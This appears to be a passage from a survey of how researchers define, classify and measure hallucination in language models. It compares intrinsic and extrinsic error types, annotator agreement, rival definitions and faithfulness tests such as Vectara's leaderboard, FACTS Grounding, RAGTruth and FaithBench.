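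Goyal and Durrett examined 100 summaries that the pretrained model BART wrote for XSum articles and found that 60% of the errors were extrinsic and 40% intrinsic. In 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries by ten models, most errors were intrinsic and extrinsic ones were rare. Many of the errors came from shortening or merging sentences. One summary placed two boys from Delaware in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. Goyal and Durrett attribute the extrinsic errors on XSum partly to its unfaithful reference summaries, and the intrinsic ones to training that teaches a model to combine distant parts of an article.

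That explanation fits the difference between the datasets, but different models also wrote the two sets of summaries. Goyal and Durrett provide somewhat better evidence. They used a detector to find unsupported words in XSum's reference summaries and changed the training to account for them. The resulting models wrote more factual summaries than models with standard training. This supports the suspicion from 2020 that mismatched training pairs cause errors, though it doesn't show that those errors are mainly extrinsic.

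The split between the two types also depends on what annotators count. Cao and colleagues' count of names, dates and numbers, described in the previous section, also used BART summaries of XSum articles. Only 6% of their unsupported items were intrinsic, against 40% of the errors in Goyal and Durrett's sample. Part of the gap arises because Cao and colleagues included true additions, but without those the intrinsic share is still only about 12%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from events and descriptions, which Cao and colleagues did not count, since a model can get every name right and still assign an action to the wrong person.

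This also explains why a crude test works well for names and numbers. Cao and colleagues could correctly classify 92.9% of items as supported or unsupported just by checking whether they appeared in the article. Their trained classifier was barely better, at 93.1%.

They found that slightly more than half of the extrinsic items were true. This share is a minimum, because the annotators counted an item as non-factual when they could find nothing online to confirm or refute it. It also applies only to single names, dates and numbers in summaries by one model.

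Cao and colleagues based their remedy on whether items were factual rather than on whether they were intrinsic or extrinsic. They trained a summariser with a penalty for items that their classifier marked as non-factual, but not for additions it marked as factual. The summaries became more factual by automatic measures and stayed about as abstractive, so the improvement did not come simply from copying the article.

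Results from one set of summaries may not carry over to another. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues pooled the annotations of nine datasets into a collection called AggreFact and grouped them by the model that wrote the summaries. The performance of automatic checkers varied significantly with the type of model, so an average over old and new systems can be a poor guide to how well a checker handles the newer ones.

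### How well people agree

The annotation projects report agreement in different ways, some as kappa scores and one as plain percentages, which do not correct for chance.

| Study | Annotators | What they decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Three trained annotators | Whether each word is faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic | Kappa 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Three crowd workers | Whether a sentence is factual | Kappa 0.58 |
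| Pagnoni and colleagues | Three crowd workers | Which of eight categories an error belongs to | Kappa 0.39 |
| Goyal and Durrett | The two authors | Which spans are errors | 74% |
| Goyal and Durrett | The two authors | Which category a shared error belongs to | 84% |
| Cao and colleagues | Two authors and three graduate students | Which of four labels each name, date or number gets | Kappa 0.81 |

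None of these figures separately measures how well annotators agreed on whether an error was intrinsic or extrinsic. Like the 2020 scores, the kappa reported by Cao and colleagues also reflects agreement on whether an item is supported at all. Only about 2% of their items were intrinsic, so the annotators could have disagreed about most of those items with little effect on the overall score.

Goyal and Durrett come closest to a direct measurement. If we take both rates at face value, their two annotators agreed on the location and category of an error about 62% of the time. But the appendix does not specify whether "category" includes the intrinsic/extrinsic split or only broader groups such as entity and event. The comparison also covered only 50 summaries, and the annotators had designed the scheme themselves.

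Pagnoni and colleagues' results suggest that people find it easier to recognise an error than to classify it. When all three workers agreed that a sentence was not factual, their kappa for the category was 0.39, which the researchers call moderate but which is only fair on the usual scale. The majority verdict on the simpler question of whether a sentence was factual matched an expert's well, with a kappa of 0.86 on 201 sentences. An earlier study had reached 0.65 with three crowd workers. Pagnoni and colleagues credit the improvement to their detailed categories, which give workers something definite to look for. Detailed categories may therefore be useful even if people often disagree about which one applies, although the training and continuous tests must have helped too.

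Annotators also disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, examined 154 English outputs from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps many annotators' markings separate. They scored how closely each annotator's markings matched the majority of the others, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.65 for character overlap but 0.29 for exactly matching spans. Under the 2020 rule, such differences can change whether an error is labelled intrinsic or extrinsic. For example, "Nigel" alone is a word from outside the article, but "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" is made up mostly of the article's words.

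### Whether the types overlap or leave gaps

The 2022 types cannot overlap for a single claim and a consistent source, but the 2020 definitions separate the types less clearly. Maynez and colleagues first describe extrinsic hallucination as adding information that is "not directly inferable" from the document, and later as output that ignores the source altogether. The first wording covers every hallucination, since no one can infer from the article that Khan had been mayor either. The second is too narrow to cover "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The annotators presumably relied on examples and the two pilot rounds to tell the two types apart.

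Under the 2022 rule, the categories can overlap again when there is more than one source. Ji and colleagues note that a question-answering system may retrieve documents that contradict each other. An answer that one document supports and another contradicts is both faithful and intrinsically hallucinated, unless someone decides which document takes precedence. A chatbot that works from both a conversation and a background text can have the same problem.

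Some bad outputs fit neither type because they make no claim. Ji and colleagues describe translation systems that repeat themselves. One system turned a German sentence about producing 30 million pizzas in 1995 into a passage that kept returning to "the US" without asserting anything definite. Most translation researchers reserved the word hallucination for outputs that had lost all connection with the original. In another example, a sentence about stricter controls came out as "Blood alone moves the wheel of history". That claim is extrinsic under the rule, and so is the remark that Mike went to the bookstore "happily", although the first system failed completely and the second only added a detail.

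Later authors dealt with this gap by narrowing the subject. Belikova and Rykov keep the three relations of the 2022 rule, in which the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined, but they consider only declarative text that can be true or false. Within that limit, the types cover every case by definition. Liu and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for errors that imply a false picture of the world the output is supposed to describe. Under that definition, a garbled sentence would presumably be an error but not a hallucination.

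Neither type covers what an output leaves out. The Ebola passage also reports that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready that year, although clinical trials have started. A summary that mentioned only the trials would be faithful under both rules, yet it could give readers the wrong impression. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), Kees van Deemter examined existing classifications of both hallucination and omission in descriptions of data and proposed a logic-based synthesis. He argued that researchers were still unclear about important aspects of evaluating generated text.

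The basic logical tools were already in use. Ji and colleagues describe a method by Dušek and Kasner that tests entailment in both directions. If the data *D* do not entail the text *T*, the text contains a hallucination. If the text does not entail the data, it omits something. The two tests have four possible outcomes:

| | *T* entails *D* | *T* does not entail *D* |
|---|---|---|
| ***D* entails *T*** | Complete and faithful | Omission only |
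| ***D* does not entail *T*** | Addition only | Omission together with an addition or a contradiction |

A contradiction can occur only in the last cell. A text that both contradicted and entailed the data could be true only if the data were both true and false, so it would contradict itself. Any self-consistent text that contradicts its data must therefore also omit the fact it got wrong. For example, a report that gives Houston's record as 18–4 instead of 18–5 omits the fifth loss. A report that gives 18–5 and adds that the team has won six of its last seven games can still be complete.

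Intrinsic errors thus always lose information from the source, while extrinsic errors need not. The two tests cannot identify an intrinsic error without a third test for contradiction, because a text that omits one fact and adds an unrelated one gets the same two results. The test for omission is also of little use for summaries, which are supposed to leave out most of the article.

Errors in any of these categories can be serious or minor. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a system that summarises a medical consultation. If it wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, whereas the same mistake about the patient's wife will probably do no harm. Either mistake could be intrinsic or extrinsic, depending on what was said in the consultation. Additions can even do harm because they are true, as when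 a model reproduces someone's phone number from its training data. Ji and colleagues count this as hallucination because the number is not in the source.

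## 2023 to 2025: rival definitions for models that answer without a document

People who ask a chatbot when the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine rarely include an article about it. The question alone neither supports nor contradicts any date, so under the 2022 rule both the correct answer, 2019, and a wrong one, such as 1987, would be extrinsic hallucinations. Any answer that doesn't contradict the question gets this label, whether it is right or wrong.

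Closed-book questions, which a model must answer using only the knowledge stored in its parameters, were not new, but chatbots made them the normal case. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, observe that most generation tasks now consist of an instruction alone. The intrinsic/extrinsic distinction stayed in use, and *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) calls it the conventional classification, with the prompt as the source. Other researchers tried using the facts of the world, the truth of the prompt or the model's training data as the reference instead. Some of them kept the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but applied them to very different comparisons from the original one.

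### Facts about the world as the reference

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2023, replaced the pair with two other types. A factuality hallucination is a discrepancy between the output and verifiable real-world facts. A faithfulness hallucination is a departure from the user's input or a lack of consistency within the output. Their reason was that language models are open-ended systems whose hallucinations are mostly factual errors, and that users expect these systems to follow instructions. They divided the two types further:

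- factual contradiction, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone;
- factual fabrication, which nobody can verify, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed;
- instruction inconsistency, as when a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers that it is Paris;
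- context inconsistency, as when an article says that the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region and the summary says that it rises in mountain ranges;
- logical inconsistency, as when a model correctly reduces an equation to 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3.

The first two resemble intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination with the world as the source. Instruction inconsistency fits the list less well, because "The capital of France is Paris" is true and the model's only mistake was to ignore the request. The main types can also overlap. If the article about the Nile is right, the summary is both unfaithful and false.

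Huang and colleagues check claims against real-world facts, so it doesn't matter where the model got a claim. If a model says that Edison invented the light bulb because its training text often repeated that mistake, they count the answer as a hallucination. They also list outdated answers among the errors that arise when a question goes beyond a model's knowledge.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, argued that the versatility of language models had already broadened the definition of hallucination beyond conflicts with the source. They distinguished three types by what the output conflicts with. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user provided, as when a summary changes a friend's name from Hill to Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts something the model wrote earlier, as when a reply about the NBA commissioner begins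 with Adam Silver and ends with his predecessor, Stern. A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established world knowledge or cannot be verified against it. In their example, a model named the wrong woman as the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal.

The two surveys use "context" differently. Huang and colleagues mean the material the user supplied, so they count the error about the Nile as a context inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues would call the same error input-conflicting, because by "context" they mean the model's own earlier text.

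"Conflicting" also covers more than contradictions. Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content, such as an idea for a research paper, as fact-conflicting in order to have a clear standard, though they acknowledge that researchers disagree about such content. In a later revision, they describe giving Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asking which temple in Japan his mentor returned to. The model answered "Eihei-ji", although the paragraphs never mention the temple. Zhang and colleagues call this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination, but nothing in their description suggests that the paragraphs contradict the answer, so it would be extrinsic under the 2022 rule.

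When a model answers without a document, its answer can be checked against facts about the world instead. But Zhang and colleagues point out that there is no authoritative record of all facts, and that it can be hard to choose the right knowledge base for a given prompt and answer.

### Whether the prompt is true

Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) wanted categories that would fit any task. In *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, they called a hallucination in response to a factually correct prompt a "factual mirage" and one in response to a false prompt a "silver lining", then split each category into intrinsic and extrinsic.

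| Prompt | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| True (factual mirage) | A correct answer with extra facts: Paris is "also the world fashion capital". | A departure from the facts: the Eiffel Tower opened on the centenary of the "European Civil War". (It was the French Revolution.) |
| False (silver lining) | An unconvincing story: mobile phone numbers are becoming public because of a right-to-information policy. | A detailed and persuasive story: Elon Musk married Kamala Harris in front of 50 guests. |

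Neither pair of labels has much to do with the original distinction. When the prompt is true, an intrinsic hallucination adds correct information and an extrinsic one states something false. When the prompt is false, an intrinsic hallucination is an unconvincing story and an extrinsic one is convincing. A correct addition is intrinsic here, though it was extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues and for Ji and colleagues.

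To apply this scheme, the researchers gave 15 models tweets from the New York Times as true prompts and headlines from the fact-checking site PolitiFact as false ones. They collected 75,000 passages, and crowd workers labelled the sentences. Of about 129,600 annotated sentences in the published totals, 49% fall into the two intrinsic categories. Rawte and colleagues nevertheless describe intrinsic hallucinations as relatively minor, and they left variations in them out of their index for ranking models. The 49% cannot be compared with any rate from the summarisation studies, because it counts harmless additions and unconvincing falsehoods rather than contradictions of a source.

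### The training data as the reference

Weng (2024), in *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs*, an essay on her website, noted that people had begun to use "hallucination" for mistakes in general. She limited the term to fabricated output that neither the provided context nor world knowledge supports, and divided it into two types. An in-context hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the source content in the context. An extrinsic hallucination is output that has no basis in the pre-training dataset, the large text collection from which a model first learns.

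Searching that dataset for conflicts every time a model answers would be impractical. Weng therefore treats it as a proxy for world knowledge, so in practice the second requirement is that outside evidence can confirm the output. This check gives different results from her definition, which refers to the training data, when those data are wrong or out of date. She adds that a model should say so when it does not know a fact.

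Bang and colleagues kept the training data as the reference and rejected the world as a substitute for it. They define the types as follows:

- An extrinsic hallucination is "not consistent with the *training data*", and the input context can neither support nor refute it.
- An intrinsic hallucination is "not consistent with the *input context*". It contradicts the input or lacks support in it.

They also offer an explanation for each type. They say extrinsic hallucination reflects a model's limited absorption of its training data and its failure to recognise what it does not know, while intrinsic hallucination reflects a failure to stay consistent with the input during generation. Annotators who apply the definitions only compare texts, so they do not test either explanation.

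The new definitions move the boundary between the two labels, although Bang, Ji and Pascale Fung, who also co-wrote the 2022 survey, present them as aligned with it. Under the survey's definitions, an addition that the source neither supports nor contradicts was only extrinsic. Under the new ones, it is intrinsic because the input does not support it, and also extrinsic if the training data do not support it either.

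*The Map of Misbelief*, published later in 2025, goes further in the same direction. It attributes the training-data sense of "extrinsic" to the 2022 survey, although that survey compared claims with the source. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as an output that "contradicts or oversteps the given input context", explicitly including cases where a model invents details that the context omits. One of its tests of intrinsic hallucination pairs passages with questions, half of which have no answer in the passage. A model that answers such a question anyway usually adds something the passage does not contain. Most of these errors would be extrinsic under the 2022 rule, so the paper's results on detecting "intrinsic" hallucination partly concern errors that another researcher would call extrinsic.

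### Five outputs under seven definitions

The five cases below show how these choices affect the labels given to the same outputs. In four of them, the user has told the model to work only from the sentence "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019".

- Wrong date: the FDA approved the vaccine in 2021.
- True addition: the vaccine's brand name is Ervebo.
- False addition: the vaccine requires three doses.
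- Outdated answer: there is no document. A user asks about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Games in Paris, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 says that they took place in Tokyo.
- Invented name: the user asks who led the vaccine's trials, and the model makes up a person who appears in neither the sentence nor the training data.

| Definition | Wrong date | True addition | False addition | Outdated answer | Invented name |
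|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues | Faithfulness and factuality | Faithfulness | Faithfulness and factuality | Factuality | Faithfulness and factuality |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input- and fact-conflicting | Input-conflicting | Input- and fact-conflicting | Fact-conflicting | Input- and fact-conflicting |
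| Rawte and colleagues | Extrinsic (mirage) | Intrinsic (mirage) | Extrinsic (mirage) | Extrinsic (mirage) | Extrinsic (mirage) |
| Weng | In-context | Not a hallucination | Extrinsic | Not by the definition; extrinsic by the proxy | Extrinsic |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Both | Not a hallucination | Both |
| *The Map of Misbelief* | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Both | Not a hallucination | Both |

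Only a few of these entries, such as the outdated answer that Bang and colleagues discuss, come from examples in the works themselves. The others apply each definition's wording as literally as possible, and its authors might disagree with some of them. The entries in the true addition column are the least certain. Huang and colleagues criticise a summary for adding that a Dr. Kim comes from South Korea, which the article does not mention, and Zhang and colleagues criticise the answer about the temple. Neither group says whether it would object to an addition that is plainly correct and useful.

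The mention of Ervebo is an intrinsic hallucination, an extrinsic one or not a hallucination, depending on the definition. The wrong date is easier to classify, since most of the definitions cover conflicts with the document. The exception is the scheme of Rawte and colleagues, who call the error extrinsic.

The invented name matters most for anyone comparing test results. Ji and colleagues class it as extrinsic, but it can count as intrinsic under Bang and colleagues' definition, and *The Map of Misbelief* explicitly classes it as intrinsic. A reported rate of "intrinsic hallucination" may therefore cover only contradictions, or also everything the model added. Many models add far more than they contradict, as the summaries of XSum articles showed, so the choice of definition could change the rate by a factor of several.

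### Is a factual error always a hallucination?

The definitions disagree about the outdated answer for a different reason. Huang et al. and Zhang et al. count it as a hallucination because it is false. Bang et al. do not, because the model's training data supported it. They argue that both surveys confuse hallucination with factuality, and that researchers need separate tests for the two.

They argue that a test of factuality needs a reference outside the model, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. For hallucination, they propose using the text the model learned from and the input it received as the reference. Researchers would then not have to settle a public controversy before judging an answer. A controversial statement is not a hallucination under this definition if the training data contain evidence for it.

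Their examples show that falsehood and hallucination can each occur without the other. The answer "Tokyo" is false but not hallucinated. In another example, a document says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and a user asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is factually correct but commits an intrinsic hallucination. If a model says the latest Summer Games were in Cape Town, which has never hosted them, its answer is both false and hallucinated.

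The remedies differ as well. Developers can reduce hallucination by training a model to decline when it is unsure, but the model learns no new facts this way. To correct "Tokyo", they would have to supply newer information, for example by letting the model retrieve documents. This seems to be the strongest part of the argument, because developers cannot tell which measure would help from a single error rate that mixes invented answers with outdated ones.

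The main difficulty is that researchers usually cannot inspect the proposed reference, because developers rarely disclose their full training data. Even with access, they would face the expense of searching it that Weng describes. Bang and colleagues instead assume that the training data of most advanced models include Wikipedia. They take questions from its pages, and to test knowledge outside the data they ask about things that do not exist. These substitutes are sensible, but checking an answer against Wikipedia is also an ordinary way to check whether it is true. The researchers preserve some of the difference between consistency with the training data and factuality by excluding internet searches, which could return facts newer than the model. For most stable facts, though, tests of the two would probably give the same result.

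Training data also contain contradictions. Under *HalluLens*'s rule, an output is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Zhang and colleagues note that these datasets contain trillions of tokens from the web, including fabricated, outdated and biased material. Many falsehoods must have support somewhere in such a collection, and nobody can show that a claim has none without searching all of it. Bang and colleagues add that contradictory data can also lead a model to produce something that matches no part of the data, which would be a hallucination. It may be impossible to tell from the output alone whether any of the data supports it.

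Training data can support a falsehood, such as the story that Edison invented the light bulb. Huang and colleagues call it a hallucination when a model repeats the story, while Bang and colleagues call it a factuality problem that a different test should catch. The second position is consistent, but a student who copies the answer into an essay is misled either way. A low hallucination rate under Bang and colleagues' definition therefore does not mean that a model's answers are true.

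The phrase "consistent with the training data" is also unclear. Bang and colleagues describe a model that gives details about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. The training data presumably contain nothing that contradicts the shop's existence, so the answer can count as a hallucination only if claims need positive support. But under that rule, a correct sum of two large numbers that never appeared together in training might also lack support. Treating whatever follows from the data as supported could solve this, but a judge would then have to decide which inferences are allowed, as with the green jackets in the golf summaries. Bang and colleagues make an exception for fiction, where users want a model to invent things.

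*The Map of Misbelief* supports separating the types in this way but objects to the contrast between faithfulness and factuality, arguing that it treats any factually correct output as faithful, even if the output contradicts the input. Its example is a model that corrects a document's wrong date for the founding of Google. This description is unfair to the earlier work, because Ji and colleagues had already kept the two properties apart, and Huang and colleagues would classify the Google answer as a context inconsistency.

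The paper also argues that the older contrast confuses the source of an error with the standard used to judge it. Its own categories have a similar weakness. It describes extrinsic hallucination both as a failure to recognise or retrieve knowledge that the model "ostensibly possesses" and as a gap in the model's knowledge. A model that has never learned a fact has a different problem from one that has learned it and fails to recall it.

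*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) does not separate hallucination from factuality. It describes extrinsic hallucinations as ones that "contradict the training data or external reality". This definition combines the two references that Bang and colleagues had separated, so the answer "Tokyo" again counts as an extrinsic hallucination.

### Proposals for a single definition

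The most developed attempt to bring these definitions together is by Liu and colleagues, who published it in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Their framework builds a formula on the three choices described in the first section. Let *W* be the reference, *P* the policy for conflicts, *x* the input and *C*(*y*) the set of claims in an output *y*. A function *T* marks each claim as true, false or unknown. An output is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false:

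*y* hallucinates ⇔ there is a claim *c* in *C*(*y*) for which *T*<sub>*W*,*P*</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false

This definition works well for closed-book questions, because a reference can exist even if the model sees none of it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and the model names Haruki Murakami. Nothing in the prompt contradicts that answer, but the official records show that Jon Fosse won.

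The formula covers fewer of the errors once called extrinsic, because it does not count unknown claims as hallucinations. In another example, a retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no capital. The model replies that its capital is Freedstadt and that it has two million inhabitants. Liu and colleagues mark the capital as false and the population as unknown, so the population figure alone would not make the answer a hallucination. Unsupported additions, the largest group of errors in the 2020 study, would count only if the chosen reference makes them false. That depends on how complete the reference is, as with the photograph of the chest of drawers. In their example of a news summary, Liu and colleagues stipulate that the article describes the events completely, which could make a claim missing from the article false instead of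 unknown.

Most of the rival definitions fit into this framework. If *W* is the training data, it gives something close to the extrinsic hallucinations of Bang and colleagues, and if *W* is real-world facts, it gives those of Huang and colleagues. The framework doesn't specify which *W* to use. Liu and colleagues say they do not want to proclaim one true definition, and they concede that open-ended questions have no single complete reference. They recommend stating a fixed reference, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. The framework works best in artificial settings such as a chess game, where a program has the position and can check every claim about it.

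Liu and colleagues also want to reserve the word "hallucination" for a wrong internal picture of the world, excluding cases in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned from training to sound confident. Their formula cannot exclude those cases because it compares claims with a reference, so a confident false answer meets the condition whatever picture the model had. They seem to accept this elsewhere in the paper, where they write that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. The formal definition is therefore still an output-type classification, which sorts errors by how the output relates to a reference, regardless of what produced them.

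Other proposals have not settled the matter either. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) formally defines a response as a hallucination if the question-response pair falls outside a specified set. It distinguishes factual errors, faithfulness errors and logical fallacies. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) offers what it calls a more unified and probabilistic definition, with a threshold for flagging an output. It also attributes to Huang and colleagues a distinction between intrinsic (model-driven) and extrinsic (knowledge-driven) causes. Their survey uses the two words for how an output relates to its source, so applying them to causes adds another meaning.

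None of these definitions appears to have become standard. *The Map of Misbelief* adopted much of *HalluLens*'s terminology and some of its tests, but general surveys did not. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), published four months after *HalluLens*, still describes hallucination as plausible but nonfactual content. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) presents the source-based pair alongside Huang and colleagues' scheme, and says that a factuality hallucination may consist of intrinsic or extrinsic ones.

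## Tests that supply a document, 2023 to 2026

A test that supplies a document avoids part of the dispute over definitions, because the reference is a text that anyone with access to the test can read. The designers still have to choose who compares the outputs with the document, how much text each verdict covers, and whether contradictions and unsupported additions get separate labels. These choices can greatly affect the measured error rate. In 2025, one OpenAI model had an error rate below 1% on one such test and above 12% on another.

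### From a document to an error rate

To measure faithfulness, researchers give models documents and a task such as summarising, then have a judge compare each output with its document. The judge can be a person, but people are slow and expensive. It can also be an entailment classifier, which is a model trained to score whether one text supports another, or a general language model given the document, the output and marking instructions. Researchers call both kinds of automatic judge detectors.

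Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, has run a public leaderboard of summarisation errors since 2023. Its detector is a classifier called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). The test works as follows:

1. The model under test receives an article and a prompt asking for a short factual summary. The prompt includes the rules "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge."
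2. The model writes a summary of at most 20% of the article's length, or a set sentence stating that it cannot summarise the text.
3. HHEM compares the summary with the article and computes one number between 0 and 1.
4. If the number is below 0.5, the summary counts as hallucinated.
5. Vectara divides the number of hallucinated summaries by the number of summaries the model wrote, leaving out refusals.

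Suppose the article is the sentence "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019." One summary changes the year to 2021, and another adds the correct brand name, Ervebo. If HHEM gives the first a score of 0.2 and the second 0.4, both count as hallucinated. The published rate does not distinguish the contradiction from the true addition. Vectara describes the leaderboard as a measure of factuality, but HHEM compares the summary only with the article, so a summary that copies the article's mistake should pass.

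Leaving out refusals can make a model that refuses hard articles look more accurate than it is. Suppose HHEM flags 100 of a model's 1,000 summaries, a rate of 10%, and 60 of the flagged summaries are of the 200 hardest articles. If the model had refused those 200 articles, its rate would have been 40 out of 800, or 5%. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its list of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95%.

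The length of a summary also affects how likely it is to be flagged. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, and one unsupported claim is enough for HHEM to flag the summary, it will flag about 5% of summaries with five claims (1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>) and 14% of those with fifteen. Vectara found higher rates for longer articles, and some of that increase may come from longer summaries, since the limit on their length grows with the article.

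The detector's own mistakes also affect the published rate. Let *r* be the true share of bad summaries, *s* the share of bad summaries that the detector flags, and *f* the share of good summaries that it flags by mistake. Then:

published rate = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

If a detector caught 80% of errors (*s*) and wrongly flagged 5% of correct outputs (*f*), a model with a true error rate of 3% would get a published rate of about 7%, and a model with a true rate of 6% would get 9.5%. The second model makes twice as many errors, but its published rate is only about 30% higher. Rankings can also be wrong if a detector makes more false alarms about one model's style of writing than about another's.

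### Leaderboards that merge the two types

In late 2025, Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with 7,731 new ones because the leading models' scores had become too close together. That reason fits the argument by Bang and colleagues that scores on a good test should vary more between models than between repeated runs of the same model. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and include legal, medical and technical texts.

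Rates rose for the leading models. The lowest was 3.3%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model. Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Vectara notes that these are "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, but does not test why they did worse. They might add more of their own inferences, which the prompt forbids, or write longer summaries.

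A model's measured hallucination rate can differ greatly between tests. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had a rate of 0.8% on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* of August 2025, which still used the old articles, but 12.5% on another Vectara leaderboard, where a language model judges the outputs with the help of human-annotated examples. The second leaderboard also uses different documents and includes question answering and descriptions of data, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the judge. Vectara had earlier argued against using language models as judges because they are slow and expensive, and because a model judging a similar model's work can create an "echo chamber". It later adopted one because of the limitations of existing detectors.

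FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024), a test with 1,719 examples, uses language models as judges. The judges first disqualify any response that does not meet the user's request, then decide whether the document supports everything in each remaining response. Without the first step, a model could score well by copying a sentence from the document. Maynez and colleagues noticed the same weakness in their entailment score in 2020. The final score averages the verdicts of three judge models to limit the effect of any one judge's bias. In the first ranking, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash came top of nine models with 83.6%.

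A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a second version as part of a larger set of tests. Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, runs the tests and keeps some examples private so that developers cannot train models on them. Vectara also keeps its articles private. This protects the tests from leaks, but outsiders cannot check the verdicts on those examples.

On the second version of FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model stays within a supplied document, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, each with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much higher on a companion test of knowledge recalled without a document (76.4% against 63.2%). Vectara's results also show that a more capable model can be less faithful to a document. Neither set of results covers models released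 in 2026, so newer models may not follow this pattern.

Both leaderboards combine contradictions and unsupported additions into a single rate. That rate is enough for a buyer who wants a model that stays within its documents, but it is less useful to a developer trying to lower it, because misread dates and true but unrequested background facts may need different fixes.

### Tests that keep the types apart

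RAGTruth covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt. Annotators marked the unsupported spans in the answers with four labels, as Belikova and Rykov describe: evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information and subtle baseless information. "Conflict" matches "intrinsic" as Ji and colleagues use the term, and "baseless information" matches "extrinsic". "Evident" and "subtle" describe how explicit the error is. In the Ebola example, the year 2021 would presumably be an evident conflict, while calling the vaccine "long-awaited" might be subtle baseless information.

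FaithBench, a collection of summaries by language models, also accounts for whether a reader would mind the error. Its annotators could label a possible hallucination "questionable" if it was unclear whether it was one, "benign" if it was acceptable, or "unwanted". They divided only the unwanted ones into intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, and extrinsic errors, which are neither supported by the source nor factual.

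FaithBench's definition of "extrinsic" is therefore narrower than Ji and colleagues'. The three invented doses of Ebola vaccine would be extrinsic under both definitions, but the brand name Ervebo would probably count as benign in FaithBench. An annotator using FaithBench's labels has to check additions against outside facts as well as the document.

The human labels in FaithBench can also be used to test detectors, and the best one reached a balanced accuracy of only 62%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad summaries that a detector flags and the share of good ones that it passes, so guessing would give 50%. FaithBench includes only difficult cases, so detectors should do better on ordinary summaries, but difficult cases can still make rankings unreliable. With *s* at 62% and *f* at 38%, the formula above gives almost indistinguishable published rates of 38.7% and 39.4%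 for models with true rates of 3% and 6%.

The table compares the five main tests. The last column refers to contradictions and unsupported additions.

| Test | What the model writes | What the labels distinguish | Are the two types separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers based on retrieved passages | Conflict or baseless information, each evident or subtle | Yes, under other names |
| FaithBench | Summaries | Questionable, benign or unwanted; unwanted errors are intrinsic or extrinsic | Yes, for unwanted errors only |
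| FaithEval | Answers based on altered documents | Whether the document lacks the answer, conflicts with itself or is false | Not directly |
| FACTS Grounding | Responses to requests about a document | Fully supported or not | No |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Summaries | Hallucinated or not | No |

Even tests that separate the types divide them differently. Belikova and Rykov compared the categories of many tests and found that they match many-to-many. For instance, RAGTruth's baseless information can correspond to either FaithBench's unwanted extrinsic errors or its benign ones. FActScore, which checks single facts, has only the label "unsupported" for errors that RAGTruth would divide between conflict and baseless information. Someone who wants to combine the results of two tests would therefore have to go back to the outputs, because renaming the labels is not enough.

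Some schemes add labels that the division into two types lacks. ANAH, for example, labels sentences as free of hallucination, contradictory, unverifiable or "No Fact". The last label is for sentences with nothing to check.

### Documents that are wrong on purpose

FaithEval instead alters the documents. Some lack the answer to the question, some contradict themselves, and some state falsehoods. The title of the FaithEval paper gives the example of a moon "made of marshmallows".

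FaithEval's categories describe documents, but the type of document also limits which errors a model can make. Under the 2022 rule, a model that answers when the document lacks the answer usually produces an extrinsic hallucination, and a model that corrects a false document produces an intrinsic one. If the document contradicts itself, the rule may not give a single label.

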